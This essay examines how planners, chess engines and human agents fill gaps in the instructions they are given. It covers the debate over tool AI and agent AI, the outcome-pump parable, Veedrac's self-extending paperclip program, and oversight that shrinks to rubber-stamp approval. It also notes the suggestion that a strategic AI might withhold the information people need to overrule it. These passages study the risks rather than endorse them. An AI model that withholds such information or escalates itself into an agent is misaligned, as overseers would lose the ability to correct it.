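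Trying a different model sometimes helps too. On identical prompts, Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 agreed 95% of the time on whether to write new code or use an existing tool, but only 80% of the time on which tool. When asked which service to use for switching features on and off, Fable picked PostHog all nine times, while Opus split its nine answers among three companies. A developer who consulted only Fable might never have learned that there were other options.

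## A planner asked only for an outcome

Writers on AI safety have argued most about a planner that takes a goal, searches over plans of every kind, and prints the best one for a person to carry out. A developer who gives a coding agent an incomplete request at least knows that she will get software back, but this planner's output has no such limit. The debate began with thought experiments, long before any software could plan so freely, and still relies on them heavily.

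### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why the charity evaluator GiveWell, which he helped to run, would not recommend donations to the institute where Yudkowsky worked on the risks of advanced AI. One of his objections was that the institute took it for granted that a powerful AI would act in the world by itself. He thought it could instead work like Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores them on such things as distance and traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky called this tool AI. (The name describes a design, whereas the tool view is a claim about whose optimization a search is.)

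Karnofsky explained the difference between a tool and an agent with two short lists of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action, A, would maximize some parameter, P, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out A. A tool prints a summary of what A is, which intermediate outcomes it would probably cause, and which other actions would also produce a high P. The tool's instructions don't include making P large, so he saw no reason to expect the summary to mislead anyone, though the tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong action first.

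A tool fills gaps just as an agent does, because all the searching happens in the first step, which is the same in both lists. The second step lets the user refuse and shows her some of the alternatives, which the school's timetable solver did not do for the head teacher.

Yudkowsky replied later that year that neither step was as simple as it sounded. Route-finding programs usually use search shortcuts to find a good route quickly instead of checking every one, and those shortcuts can affect which good route they find. He argued that a general planner's answer would depend partly on the goal and partly on what made some plans easier for the algorithm to find. This is very close to the gap-filling view, although he was writing about safety rather than ownership.

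He objected to the second step because an honest summary might be useless. Deep Blue could print its next move, but the full reason for the move was a tree of billions of positions. If a planner prints a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure a cancer, people may have no way to check the prediction. If the user adds a condition that she must find the plan understandable, the search scores plans partly by her reaction, and a plan can score well by being easy to believe.

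Karnofsky answered that ordinary software developers had solved such problems many times. Google Maps, for example, doesn't represent a city the way a person does, yet people can follow its directions. That is a fair point about maps, but a driver who gets a bad route loses a few minutes and finds out the same day, while it could take years to discover that a cancer treatment is bad.

Yudkowsky also doubted that people would keep the second step. Cars adjust the fuel mix without their drivers' approval, and trading programs place orders much faster than anyone could approve them. He seems to have been largely right. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leading AI companies are now concentrating on general agents that plan and act by themselves.

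### The outcome pump

Yudkowsky's parable *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) had already described the difficulty of stating a goal. In it, an imaginary device called an outcome pump uses a tiny time machine to reset time unless a specified outcome occurs, so its user only experiences a history in which the outcome occurred. The pump can also make outcomes more or less likely. If it resets time 99% of the time when a coin lands heads and 1% of the time when it lands tails, the odds of tails go from even to 99 to 1.

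The user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and his mother is inside. The pump can't take instructions in English, so he identifies her with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, which meets his criterion because it carries her far from the centre. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

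The pump has a regret button, and its settings make any future in which the user presses the button extremely unlikely. The button fails as a safeguard when a burning beam kills the user before he can reach it, because he doesn't press it in that future either. The same problem arises when a user asks a planner for plans she will find understandable. The search then selects partly for her verdict, so her verdict is no longer an independent check.

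The user wanted his mother alive, but also unburned and not traumatized. He would sacrifice the family dog to save her, but probably not a stranger. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." The user already has some of the preferences that his wish leaves out. But Yudkowsky also asks whether saving her would be worth losing every copy of a Bach fugue, and few people will have a settled answer.

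In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky says that the parable is about how much information it would take to make a system aim at what the user wants. He says people have misread it as a claim about what an AI could understand. A very capable system might predict that the user would hate the explosion.

Some readers have objected that the pump is dangerous only when a wish greatly changes the normal odds. Suppose that, without the pump, a rescue by firefighters is 10,000 times as likely as an explosion that throws the mother clear. If the user asks only that she be 100 metres away within twenty minutes, both outcomes qualify, the ratio stays the same, and the firefighters will almost certainly rescue her. The explosion becomes more likely than the rescue only if the pump's settings favour it by a factor of more than 10,000. This could happen in the parable, where the settings favour every extra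 metre of distance. The objection is also weaker if there are no firefighters nearby, because then even a rescue is improbable.

### Harmful plans without a harmful agent

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied a similar argument to tool AI. He argued that a powerful search for anything that meets a formal criterion may return a solution its users never intended, even if the software only displays the result. In one of his examples, a real evolutionary algorithm searched for a circuit that would oscillate and found one that picked up and amplified radio signals from nearby computers in the laboratory. He also saw a danger while the search was still running, because a sophisticated program might plan how to search, and the plan could sensibly include acquiring more computing power.

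Veedrac's essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) describes a hypothetical language model that has no goals of its own, keeps no memory between answers and can't think more than about ten seconds ahead. Its user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When she asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that would prompt it for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each one, and then run all the code.

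The user reads the program and decides not to run it. If she had run it, it might have crashed or placed a dozen orders. In the worst case Veedrac describes, the program keeps rewriting and extending itself until it becomes a powerful agent devoted to paperclips. The model wrote the program without having this outcome as a goal, because training had made it good at answering questions and a program that tries many ideas at once is a good answer to hers. Forbidding such programs doesn't remove the danger, since the model's advice on running a paperclip factory could include a technology that would be disastrous if misused.

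Veedrac's essay answers Karnofsky, whose tool was supposed to be safe because it had no reason to deceive anyone. Veedrac's model has no such reason either, and its plan is still dangerous. The essay is less persuasive as a forecast, because the story simply assumes the steps from a few lines of code to a catastrophe. A commenter complained that it presents a high-level intuition as an argument, and that agency and optimization power are not independent on any reasonable definition. The opening exchange doesn't depend on those steps. In it, the user asks for a better way to get paperclips without considering whether she wants a program to place orders in her name.

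### Aiming the search

Other writers think people can use a strong search safely, though they disagree about how much its users would have to state. John Wentworth hopes that the goal and the search can be separated. *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (Wentworth, 2022) defines general-purpose search as a process that takes any problem from a fairly wide range and returns a plan that solves it. A route finder is a small example, since it accepts any two points on its map. People do something similar on a larger scale, and Wentworth gives the example of a man whose job has included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and setting the moderation rules for a website.

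Efficient searches need shortcuts, and Wentworth expects these to depend mostly on the surroundings rather than the goal. Someone with little free time would look for a gap in the calendar whether planning a shopping trip or a workout. If this holds generally, a person can change the goal without changing the rest of the search, which would fit the tool view well.

Wentworth turned the idea into a proposal in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). Researchers would learn to read a trained model's internals, find its search process and its own concept of, say, what the user intends, and make that concept the target of the search. The user would no longer have to list everything she cares about, because the concept would cover it. The proposal assumes that the model contains both the search process and the concept in a form people can recognize. Wentworth admits that somebody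 would still have to choose the right target, and that with a superintelligent system a slightly wrong one could be catastrophic.

Several commenters doubted that the goal would separate so neatly from the rest of the planner. The chess engine Stockfish is fast partly because it has specialized shortcuts for judging whether a move is likely to win, and these would be little help if someone told it to collect as many pawns as possible. Another commenter pointed out that a model limited to 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but whatever generated those plans has already made most of the choices. Wentworth replied that a system can generate new shortcuts for new goals. In a maze, for example, it can work out the straight-line distance to the exit by ignoring the walls, and explore the directions that reduce it.

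Wentworth's reply shows how a search could be both general and fast, but the search would still fill in whatever the user left unspecified. If it uses the same shortcuts for every goal, they may also favour the same sorts of plan for every goal, whoever states it. A user could then direct the search completely and still get plans that share features she never asked for.

### Smaller tasks and safer questions

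In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions the assumption that a very advanced AI would be a single mind pursuing a goal. He describes a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded task such as translating a document or designing a component. People would only have to state what they wanted from each service, because the limits of the task would rule out most unwelcome ways of providing it. A translation service can't cut off the gas, for example, though a bad translation can still do harm. But when someone wants a result that takes many services, somebody has to choose which to use and in what order. If a planning service does this, the plans it considers may once again include almost anything.

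Bengio and colleagues are more pessimistic about stating goals. They think it is probably impossible to define right and wrong behaviour formally without listing every case, and they compare the problem to writing laws without loopholes. They warn that a planner with a lot of computing power can turn a small ambiguity in its safety instructions into a large one. They therefore propose a Scientist AI that would form theories to explain its data and answer questions with probabilities, rather than pursue any goals. It could, for example, estimate the chance that an action proposed by another AI would cause a given harm, and people could then block any action that was too risky.

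Bengio and colleagues observe that an agent doesn't need the best plan, because several will be good enough. But a question about probability has one right answer, given the data and the system's starting assumptions, just as 37 × 48 does. Bengio's team designs the training objective to have a single best solution, so that more computing power brings the system closer to it.

A forecast can affect what it predicts. If publishing a forecast could decide an election, each of two opposite forecasts might come true if published, and the system would in effect pick the winner by choosing between them. To avoid this, Bengio and colleagues suggest having the system predict what would happen if it didn't exist or had no influence.

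Even so, people would have to decide which harms to ask about and how much risk to accept. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could ask a Scientist AI how to reach a goal, take the recommended action, report what happened and ask again, which would turn the system into an agent. They propose to prevent this with technical safeguards, security and law. The design therefore reduces the need to state goals well only while people use it to answer questions rather than make plans.

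### What a wider and stronger search adds

Much of this disagreement depends on the premise that the unstated part of a plan grows as a search covers more kinds of action and gets better at finding high scores. A route planner illustrates the effect of breadth because its search is narrow. Its data cover only roads and the speeds on them, so it can give the driver with a parcel to deliver by nine only a list of roads. Its plan can't include phoning the customer to move the deadline, or reporting a false emergency to clear the traffic. By limiting its data, the planner's makers excluded nearly everything the driver would object to, so she didn't have to mention any of it.

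*Agents are dangerous*, a page in an introduction to the theory of agents, points out that the only limit on what a general-purpose search can optimize is its model of the world. If the driver gives the same request to a planner that knows about telephones, the false emergency becomes a candidate plan. Bostrom's circuit is an example from a real laboratory. The search could not have found a circuit that depended on other computers' signals if it had tested its circuits in a simulation without those computers.

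The driver's objective settled 4 bits and left 6 to the search. Suppose a broader planner adds ten yes-or-no choices that don't affect when she arrives, such as whether to text the customer or play the radio. There are now 64 × 1,024 acceptable plans, so the search settles 16 bits instead of 6, while her objective still settles 4. But she may not care about any of the ten new choices. A broader search is worse for her only if it adds plans she would reject and is likely to return one.

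That likelihood depends on how strong the search is and on what she asked for. Suppose one plan in a million uses the false emergency and is faster than every ordinary plan. A planner that draws 1,000 plans at random and returns the fastest has about a 0.1% chance of returning it. With a million draws the chance is about 63%, and with ten million it is almost certain. So if she asks for the fastest plan, a stronger search is more likely to give her one that would horrify her.

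If she only asks to arrive by nine, the planner can stop at the first plan that works. One ordinary plan in 16 works, so the chance that it stops at the false emergency is about 16 in a million. A faster computer doesn't change that chance, but an earlier deadline can raise it. If only one ordinary plan in ten million could get her there by half past eight, and the false emergency still could, about ten in every eleven working plans would use the false emergency. As with the outcome pump, the danger comes from asking for something that ordinary plans rarely achieve.

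These figures assume that the planner picks at random from all possible plans and applies only the literal condition. Language models instead learn from what people write, so they tend to suggest plans a person might suggest. Yang and colleagues found that the models' plans often meet requirements nobody has stated. Someone who asks a current chatbot how to get his mother out of a burning building will almost certainly be told to call the fire brigade. Greater ability can therefore shrink the unstated part of a plan if it is used to work out what the user meant.

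This is good evidence against the idea that every wish needs a complete list of exceptions, but weaker evidence about a very strong planner. As Yudkowsky's 2024 note implies, a system can know what its user wants without searching for plans that achieve it. On easy requests it may be impossible to tell whether the system is searching for such plans, just as the coin and the right-hand end of the level could not be told apart as goals in CoinRun's training. The difference is more likely to show on requests that no ordinary plan can meet, which are the ones where people would most want a strong planner.

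Even a planner that accurately followed its user's intentions would face choices about which she had none. The driver may never have considered whether she would miss her deadline to help a stranger whose car had broken down. The planner could ask her, or list the options as Karnofsky's tool would. But the more kinds of action it considered, the more such questions it would need to ask, and she would not have time to answer them all and still deliver the parcel by nine.

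## Chess players who use engines

A chess engine is much like the tool Karnofsky described. It searches for good moves, ranks them and leaves a person to decide which one to play. Its search covers only moves on the board, so it can't suggest winning by other means, such as bribing the opponent. The objective is also complete, because the rules define exactly what counts as a win. Even so, a player who wants to win often has several moves to choose from.

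### How an engine ranks moves

An engine starts from the position on the board and tries each legal move, each reply, and so on. It can rarely search to the end of the game because there are too many possible games. Kasparov put the number at 10¹²⁰ in *The New York Review of Books* in 2010. So the engine stops earlier and scores the positions it has reached, usually in pawns, where +1 means White's advantage is worth about one extra pawn. Older engines calculated this score from rules that programmers wrote, such as the value of each piece. Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, two of the strongest engines today, use trained neural networks.

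The engine then works backwards, selecting the best move for whichever side is to play. Suppose White has two possible moves. After the first, Black can choose between positions that score +0.8 and −1.0, so that move is worth −1.0 to White. After the second, Black's choices score +0.3 and +0.2, so that move is worth +0.2 and the engine ranks it higher.

Most players believe that a game without mistakes ends in a draw, although, as *With perfect play, chess is a draw* (2026) notes, nobody has proved it. If they are right, every sound move in a level position has the same true value, and the objective of winning gives no reason to prefer one to another. An engine still ranks them. Frederic Friedel of ChessBase, the company behind the engine Fritz, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* that Fritz used to find several moves almost exactly equal in quiet positions. It would often pick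 one that no master would favour, because it scored "a millionth of a pawn better". ChessBase responded by adding more chess knowledge to the program, which changed the moves Fritz recommended without any change in its users' objective of winning.

### Twenty-two ways to win

When seven or fewer pieces remain, counting the kings, an engine can look up the result in a tablebase. Programmers build a tablebase by working backwards from every possible checkmate to find the outcome of every position it covers.

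Suppose White has a king on f6, a rook on g1 and a pawn on a2, and Black has only a king, on h8. White has 23 legal moves, and 22 of them keep a certain win. The other, rook to g7, draws by stalemate, because Black is not in check but has no legal move. On Ashby's scale, the objective of winning supplies less than a tenth of a bit toward choosing one move, and something else has to supply the other 4.5 bits or so.

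If the tablebase counts moves to checkmate, it picks king to f7. Black's king has to go to h7, and the rook mates on h1. But some tablebases count moves to the next capture or pawn move instead, because a player can claim a draw once each side has made 50 moves without either. A tablebase of this kind picks a pawn push, which delays the checkmate. Pushing the pawn one square or two scores the same, so the program needs another tie-breaking rule.

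A player who only wants to win has no reason to care which of the 22 moves she plays. She may care much more in the middle of a game, when one of two equally scored moves might lead to a slow endgame and the other to a wild attack.

### Kasparov's partnership with the machine

In the 1990s, engines were still weak enough that people could improve on their play. The year after he lost to Deep Blue, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a new format he called advanced chess, in which each player used a computer. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. Kasparov thought the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Because they helped both players avoid blunders, the players could spend more time on strategy.

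In 2005 the website Playchess held a freestyle tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Even the chess supercomputer Hydra was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. Several groups of grandmasters entered with several computers each, but the winners were two American amateurs using three computers. Garry Kasparov credited their skill in getting the machines to look deeply into positions. He concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process could beat both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

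Human–engine teams, known as centaurs, won most of the eight big freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008, so the amateurs' result in one tournament was probably more than luck. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) reviews later work by Krakowski and colleagues, who compared conventional, centaur and engine tournaments. Once the engines were strong enough, skill at ordinary chess predicted a centaur's results less well, and skill at selecting and tuning engines mattered more.

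The advantage did not last. In a 2017 freestyle tournament, an engine playing alone came first and the best centaur came third.

### Correspondence chess today

According to TechSpot, Stockfish is now rated about 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak rating of former world champion Magnus Carlsen. By the standard rating formula, a player rated 800 points lower should score about 1% of the points. This comparison is only rough because engines and people earn their ratings against different opponents.

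Strong players still use engines during serious games mainly in correspondence chess. They have days for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF), which runs the world championship, allows any engine. The 33rd championship final ended in August 2025 after almost three years. According to ICCF's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025), 126 of the 136 games were draws. The other ten were wins only because one player, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, had died. The opponents who received those wins shared the title.

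Losing used to be much more common. The player in 16th place lost six of his 16 games in the final that began in 2009, according to ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final*. The player in last place lost three games in the final that began in 2015, according to ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final*.

The 32nd final, which ended in 2022, had 17 decisive games, but most of them weren't decided by the moves played. Rees (2023), in *Stockfish vs. Stockfish*, excludes the losses of a player who withdrew and a game that someone resigned in a level position. Of the three games left, two were lost through one-move blunders.

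Other events have the same difficulty finding a winner. In August 2025 ICCF (2025) announced that 13 players had shared first place in a tournament. Shuffling the starting pieces, as in the Chess960 variant, doesn't always help. KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* (2026) reports that the organizers of a final that finished in June needed an extra tie-break, which favoured the player with the lower rating.

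### What players say they contribute

Jon Edwards, the American who won the 32nd World Correspondence Chess Championship, thinks people can still contribute long-term plans. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), he writes that when an engine gives several moves nearly the same score, a person would be "daft" to take the top one arbitrarily. He recommends studying how grandmasters have handled the same pawn structure and following a plan.

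In another article from that year, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards describes such a plan from the championship final. He wanted to get his opponent, Sergey Osipov, to push a pawn three squares, to b3, after which he expected a winning attack. It took 37 moves to get the pawn to b5. Edwards believed he could force it further, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. He tried something else, and the game ended in a draw.

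Rees, also a correspondence master, agrees that most positions leave a "surprising amount of leeway", so people can steer the game while engines keep it sound. He doubts that this steering wins games. He thinks a human and an engine together might be very slightly stronger than an engine alone, but only if the human uses the engine diligently and is sensible enough not to overrule it in critical positions.

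Some players now stress defence. In the post on perfect play, a correspondence player rated 2518 describes looking for a path back to equality that is sometimes "nearly invisible". The search may be hard work, but it would count as a human contribution only if the engine would have missed the path.

### Measuring what the player adds

The players may be adding something despite all these draws, because if each made their engine a little stronger, the gains could cancel out. A better test is to compare a centaur with the same engine playing alone. Rees comes close to this when he plays weak club players who also use Stockfish. In one season he drew both games against an opponent rated 1650. He says he has virtually no chance of winning if Stockfish rates all of that opponent's moves as good.

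Ciancarini and Pareschi give the test a formula. If P is performance, H the human, A the engine and H+A the team, the gain from working together is

P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}.

A novice with Stockfish plays far better than a novice alone, but this figure is positive only if the team also plays better than Stockfish alone. Of the 84 groups of chess studies examined, published since 2023, only seven evaluated whether people and AI were stronger together. No one seems to have measured this under controlled conditions for a top correspondence player with a current engine.

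The nearest substitute is a simulation by Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, that paired Maia, a program trained to play like a person rated 1900, with versions of Leela. When the two programs disagreed on a move, a "manager" chose between their moves. The researchers first used a Leela about as strong as Maia and had each team play 1,000 games against Stockfish, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½.

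| Who played, or who settled disagreements | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| A strong chess engine as manager | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| A manager trained only on game results | 0.54 |
| A manager that could simulate both partners and the opponent | 0.80 |

The trained manager wasn't taught the rules of chess and didn't see the proposed moves, though it learned some chess in training, such as which pieces were under attack. It did better than the expert engine, perhaps because the expert judged each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself. This fits Kasparov's lesson that managing a team takes different skills from playing well.

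But when Leela was much stronger than Maia, neither the expert nor the trained manager could make the team better than Leela alone. The manager that could simulate the game still improved the team, and it used Maia's moves sparingly. So Maia had a few valuable moves, but no practical method found them. Maia is a poor stand-in for someone like Edwards, who can spend days on research, but the same difficulty probably applies to him.

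In some positions, people still see something that an engine misses. The Spectator described an April 2025 game between Stockfish and Leela in which Leela gave up its queen to build a fortress, a position the stronger side can't break into. Humans can readily see that the fortress holds, but Stockfish missed it. Since Leela recognized the fortress, a centaur could have learned this by running a second engine.

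### Whose move is it under the rules?

In ordinary over-the-board tournaments, the rules ban engines during play and treat their suggestions as outside advice, just like help from another person. But players may use engines to prepare, and all the leading ones do. If a grandmaster plays a move from memory that Stockfish found last week, it counts as the grandmaster's own, so the ban depends on when the player gets the help rather than on who or what found the move.

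In correspondence chess, the player who submits a move gets credit for it, however they found it. In a 2025 event, the International Correspondence Chess Federation even let players claim a result from the seven-piece tablebase without playing the remaining moves.

The rule makes the player answerable for a move, whether or not the player chose it. For example, one of Edwards's two wins in the championship final came from what he calls a clerical error. His opponent, Michálek, submitted a move that gave away a knight. No engine would have recommended the move and Michálek didn't intend it, but it stood as his and he lost.

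### The right to overrule

One view is that the player chooses the move, because she can always reject the engine's suggestion. Edwards did so in an earlier game against Carlos Cruzado Dueñas. A published opening book listed only castling, and the engines of the time rated it highest because it won a pawn. Edwards saw that castling led to an endgame Black could hold. He moved a rook to b5 instead, reached a different endgame and won.

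Edwards is not a neutral source, and he admits that newer engines have found serious errors in almost all his old games. But this game shows why a high rate of agreement with an engine wouldn't prove that the engine chose the moves. Even if Edwards had played the engine's first choice on 76 of the 77 moves, almost 99%, he would still have chosen the remaining move himself, and that move probably turned a draw into a win.

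The argument for the engine is stronger when the player has no good grounds for disagreeing with it. Ciancarini and Pareschi point out that as the engine gets better, a human has fewer chances to improve its move but just as many to make it worse. Suppose the engine's first choice could be improved in only two positions out of 100. A player who overruled it in ten positions picked at random would have about a 19% chance of including at least one of those two, and she would still have to find the better move. If she knows this and always accepts the first choice, she has what economists call formal authority, but the engine determines the moves.

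Sometimes the pair is the best answer. Against Evgeny Lobanov in 2017, Edwards played a bishop move that both people and engines had overlooked, because at first glance it loses a piece. He thought of it and the computer confirmed that it worked. Without his idea the engine might not have looked far enough, and without the engine he would have been taking a large risk. (Some philosophers would go further and count the engine as part of his mind.)

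Published games can't settle how common each case is. They show the moves but not the engine's list, and a later check may give a different list, because an engine's first choice can change with its version and how long it runs. An experimenter would need to have players write down their own move before seeing the engine's, and then record the move they played. Wherever a player departed from the engine's first choice, strong engines could play out both moves many times. If the player's moves did better, she would be adding strength. If they did equally well, she would be choosing among equally good moves, as Edwards recommends. If they did worse, she would be better off not overruling the engine.

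Giving the same engine to different players would also help. If their games took different courses but nearly all ended in draws, the players would control the kind of game but not its result. Rees's and Edwards's accounts suggest that top correspondence chess now works roughly this way. A novice with Stockfish is as free to overrule it as Edwards is, but she is much less likely to know when she should.

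## Employees and contractors who fill in their instructions

People delegated goals to one another long before chess engines existed, and they usually left many details open. A correspondence chess player at least submits every move herself, whereas an employer may not learn what an employee has chosen until she receives the bill, which she usually has to pay.

Suppose Nadia, who runs a small company, tells her employee Tom to furnish a new ten-person office for no more than $9,000. Tom looks through several hundred desks, chairs and lamps and orders a set in dark green. Nadia had not thought about colour. The law still treats the order as the company's, so the company must pay for it.

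### Authority to choose

Agency law, the law of acting on someone else's behalf, calls the company the principal and Tom its agent. (Nadia can stand in for the company here.) American courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the rules published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars.

According to Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, an agent has actual authority when he reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated to him, that she wishes him to act as he does. His authority includes whatever her words imply, and acts "necessary or incidental" to her objectives. In Open Casebook's example, someone asked to repair a car's brakes doesn't need separate permission to use a half-inch socket, but the request would hardly cover opening a laboratory to develop new braking technology. Tom can likewise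 pay for delivery without asking.

Tom's authority also doesn't cover everything that fits Nadia's words. Ten battered school desks might satisfy them, but Tom could not reasonably believe that she wanted those desks. Agency law lets agents fill gaps in their instructions, but it excludes results they could not reasonably believe the principal wanted, even if a literal search might return them.

A principal may even have to honor a choice she forbade. Suppose Nadia introduces Tom to a shop as the company's buyer, then privately tells him to ask her before spending more than $500. If he orders a $900 table without asking, the shop can probably still hold the company to the order. Tom had no actual authority to place the order, but he had apparent authority, because Nadia's introduction led the shop to reasonably believe he could place it.

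She can also adopt a choice afterwards. If Tom orders an aquarium without authority and Nadia tells the seller she will keep it, she has ratified the purchase. Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, explains in *Ratification* that this binds the principal as if the agent had had authority from the start. Under the Restatement, Nadia's approval generally binds her only if she knows the important facts. She also cannot ratify just anyone's act. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* describes a case in which a marketing company sent an unlawful text message. The plaintiff sued five other parties rather than the company, arguing that they had ratified the message. The court held that a supposed principal could not ratify the act of someone who had not been acting as an agent.

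The rule for accidents is different. If Tom carelessly dents a stranger's car while collecting the lamps, the company has to pay for the damage, because an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their jobs. This is true even though Nadia didn't authorize the dent, and even if she told him to drive carefully. If she had hired an independent fitter instead, she would usually not have to pay for the fitter's careless driving. Under the Restatement's test, Tom is an employee if she controls, or has the right to control, the "manner and means" of his work.

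Someone who gives a machine an objective and lets it choose the means is more like the fitter's client than Tom's employer. This seems to support the gap-filling view. But while the stranger can sue the fitter, nobody can sue software, so excusing the person who set the objective would sometimes leave nobody to pay damages.

### Acting through someone else

Philosophers have asked how one person's act can count as another person's. Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, starts with a group that gives its spokesperson a message to deliver. Her words count as the group's announcement only because the group has authorized both her and the message, and because the audience accepts this way of making announcements.

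Many delegates have more freedom than that. Ludwig imagines giving someone a power of attorney to manage his investments as she thinks best. When she buys shares in his name, he counts as buying them. He intentionally handles his investments through her, but he does not intentionally buy those particular shares. By the same reasoning, Nadia intentionally furnished her office through Tom. She bought green desks, but she did not intentionally buy green ones.

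On this account, each view of search is partly right. The purchase is Nadia's own, as the tool view holds, but she never intended the colour, as the gap-filling view holds. Whether she "chose the furniture" depends on how much detail the description includes.

Some things can't be done through a proxy. Ludwig points out that you cannot butter your bread by having someone else butter it for you, and that citizens do not vote on legislation when their representatives do. Finding something seems to work the same way. If Tom finds an excellent chair at half price, Nadia can buy it through him, but Tom is still the one who found it. Likewise, people could request and publish the mathematical proofs of 2026 without having found them.

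Ludwig's proxies are people who intentionally act in a role, so a program probably could not be one. But he also describes objects, such as banknotes and royal seals, that have a social function because people accept that they do. A purchasing program's orders could commit a company in the same way, whether or not the program intends anything. However, the comparison with a seal fails when the program fills gaps in its instructions, because a seal has no part in deciding what the document says.

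### When the contract runs out

Nadia could try to avoid surprises by writing longer instructions. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why economists expect this to fail. Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. People can't foresee every event, and writing down all the ones they can takes time and money. Some things that matter, such as how hard Tom looked for a bargain, are also hard to prove in court.

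People sometimes leave gaps in contracts on purpose. They may plan to renegotiate once they know more, or prefer to let a court decide with better information. Leaving a gap can therefore be a sensible decision about who should choose and when.

When a contract doesn't cover a situation, someone still has to decide what to do. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart proposed in 1986 that owning an asset means having the right to make these remaining decisions about it. If the green desks turn out not to fit through the door, the company that owns them decides whether to sell them or shorten the legs. In their theory, joint profit is highest when the owner is the person whose decisions outside the contract affect it most, so a furniture showroom that depends mainly on its designer's judgment might do best if the designer owned it.

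A contract that rewards only part of the objective can also lead to worse results on the rest. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by Holmström and Milgrom, who argued that it may be better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to reward them for test scores, since the reward would draw effort away from things that tests don't measure. If Nadia paid Tom a bonus for every dollar he saved, he might buy ten chairs that are painful to sit in. Economists therefore sometimes recommend a weaker reward for the part that is easy to measure. For a machine, this would mean optimizing the stated objective less hard.

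### Approving every proposal

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a principal who keeps formal authority can lose real authority to a better-informed agent.

Suppose Nadia keeps the final say over which furniture supplier to use. The best supplier would be worth $1,000 to the company, and Tom's favourite, perhaps one that lets him work from home on delivery days, would be worth $600 on average. Some suppliers would lose the company a lot of money, so neither of them would pick one blindly. Tom has an 80% chance of learning enough about the suppliers to recommend one.

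If Nadia knows nothing about the suppliers, she should approve whatever Tom recommends, because $600 is better than nothing and much better than a blind guess. On average she gets 0.8 × $600, or $480. She can reject any recommendation but never has a reason to, so Tom chooses the supplier every time the company uses one.

Now suppose Nadia does her own research and has a 50% chance of learning which supplier is best. When she succeeds, she picks it. When she fails, she falls back on Tom's recommendation. If B is the value of her best option, α is the fraction of B that Tom's favourite gives her, and E and e are her and Tom's chances of being informed, her average gain before counting her time is

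EB + (1 − E)eαB.

With these numbers, that is $500 + $240, or $740.

But Tom gains less from his research if Nadia is likely to overrule him, so he puts less effort into it. Suppose, for simplicity, that his cost of effort rises with the square of his chance of success. Nadia's research then halves that chance, from 80% to 40%, and her average gain falls to $620.

| What happens | Average gain if Tom's favourite is worth $600 | Average gain if it is worth $900 | How often Tom decides |
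|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia does no research | $480 | $720 | 80% |
| Nadia does research and Tom tries as hard as before | $740 | $860 | 40% |
| Nadia does research and Tom tries less hard | $620 | $680 | 20% |

If Tom's favourite is worth $900, Nadia gets $720 by staying ignorant and $680 by doing her own research, even if the research costs her nothing. Giving up real authority can therefore be good management when a delegate wants nearly the same things. Managers also lose it unintentionally. Aghion and Tirole mention overload and urgency as causes, and note that thesis jury members who wait for the finished document usually have to accept it.

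The same thing happens to someone who clicks "approve" on every action an AI agent proposes. She has formal authority over the actions but no real authority. She has a weaker excuse than Nadia, because there is little sign that today's software searches less thoroughly when it expects someone to check its work. If it doesn't, the table's last row would not apply, and the main drawback of checking would be the time it takes her, which can still be substantial if the agent proposes hundreds of actions a day. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggest that a more strategic AI might have reasons to withhold the information people would need to overrule it.

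### The vase in the way

Delegating to people works well partly because they have a lot in common with the person who hires them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a worker paid to carry boxes across a room. When a vase appears in her path, she walks around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the contract of a worker hired to carry boxes includes implied terms supplied by courts and social norms. If she breaks a vase in her path, she may have to pay for it, lose future work or simply feel guilty. No fixed rule such as "disturb as little as possible" could replace her judgment. If the boxes held equipment that doctors urgently needed for trauma patients, most people would want her to go straight through the vase, though perhaps not if the patients considered it sacred. They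 conclude that AI will need to be able to predict what a community would condemn.

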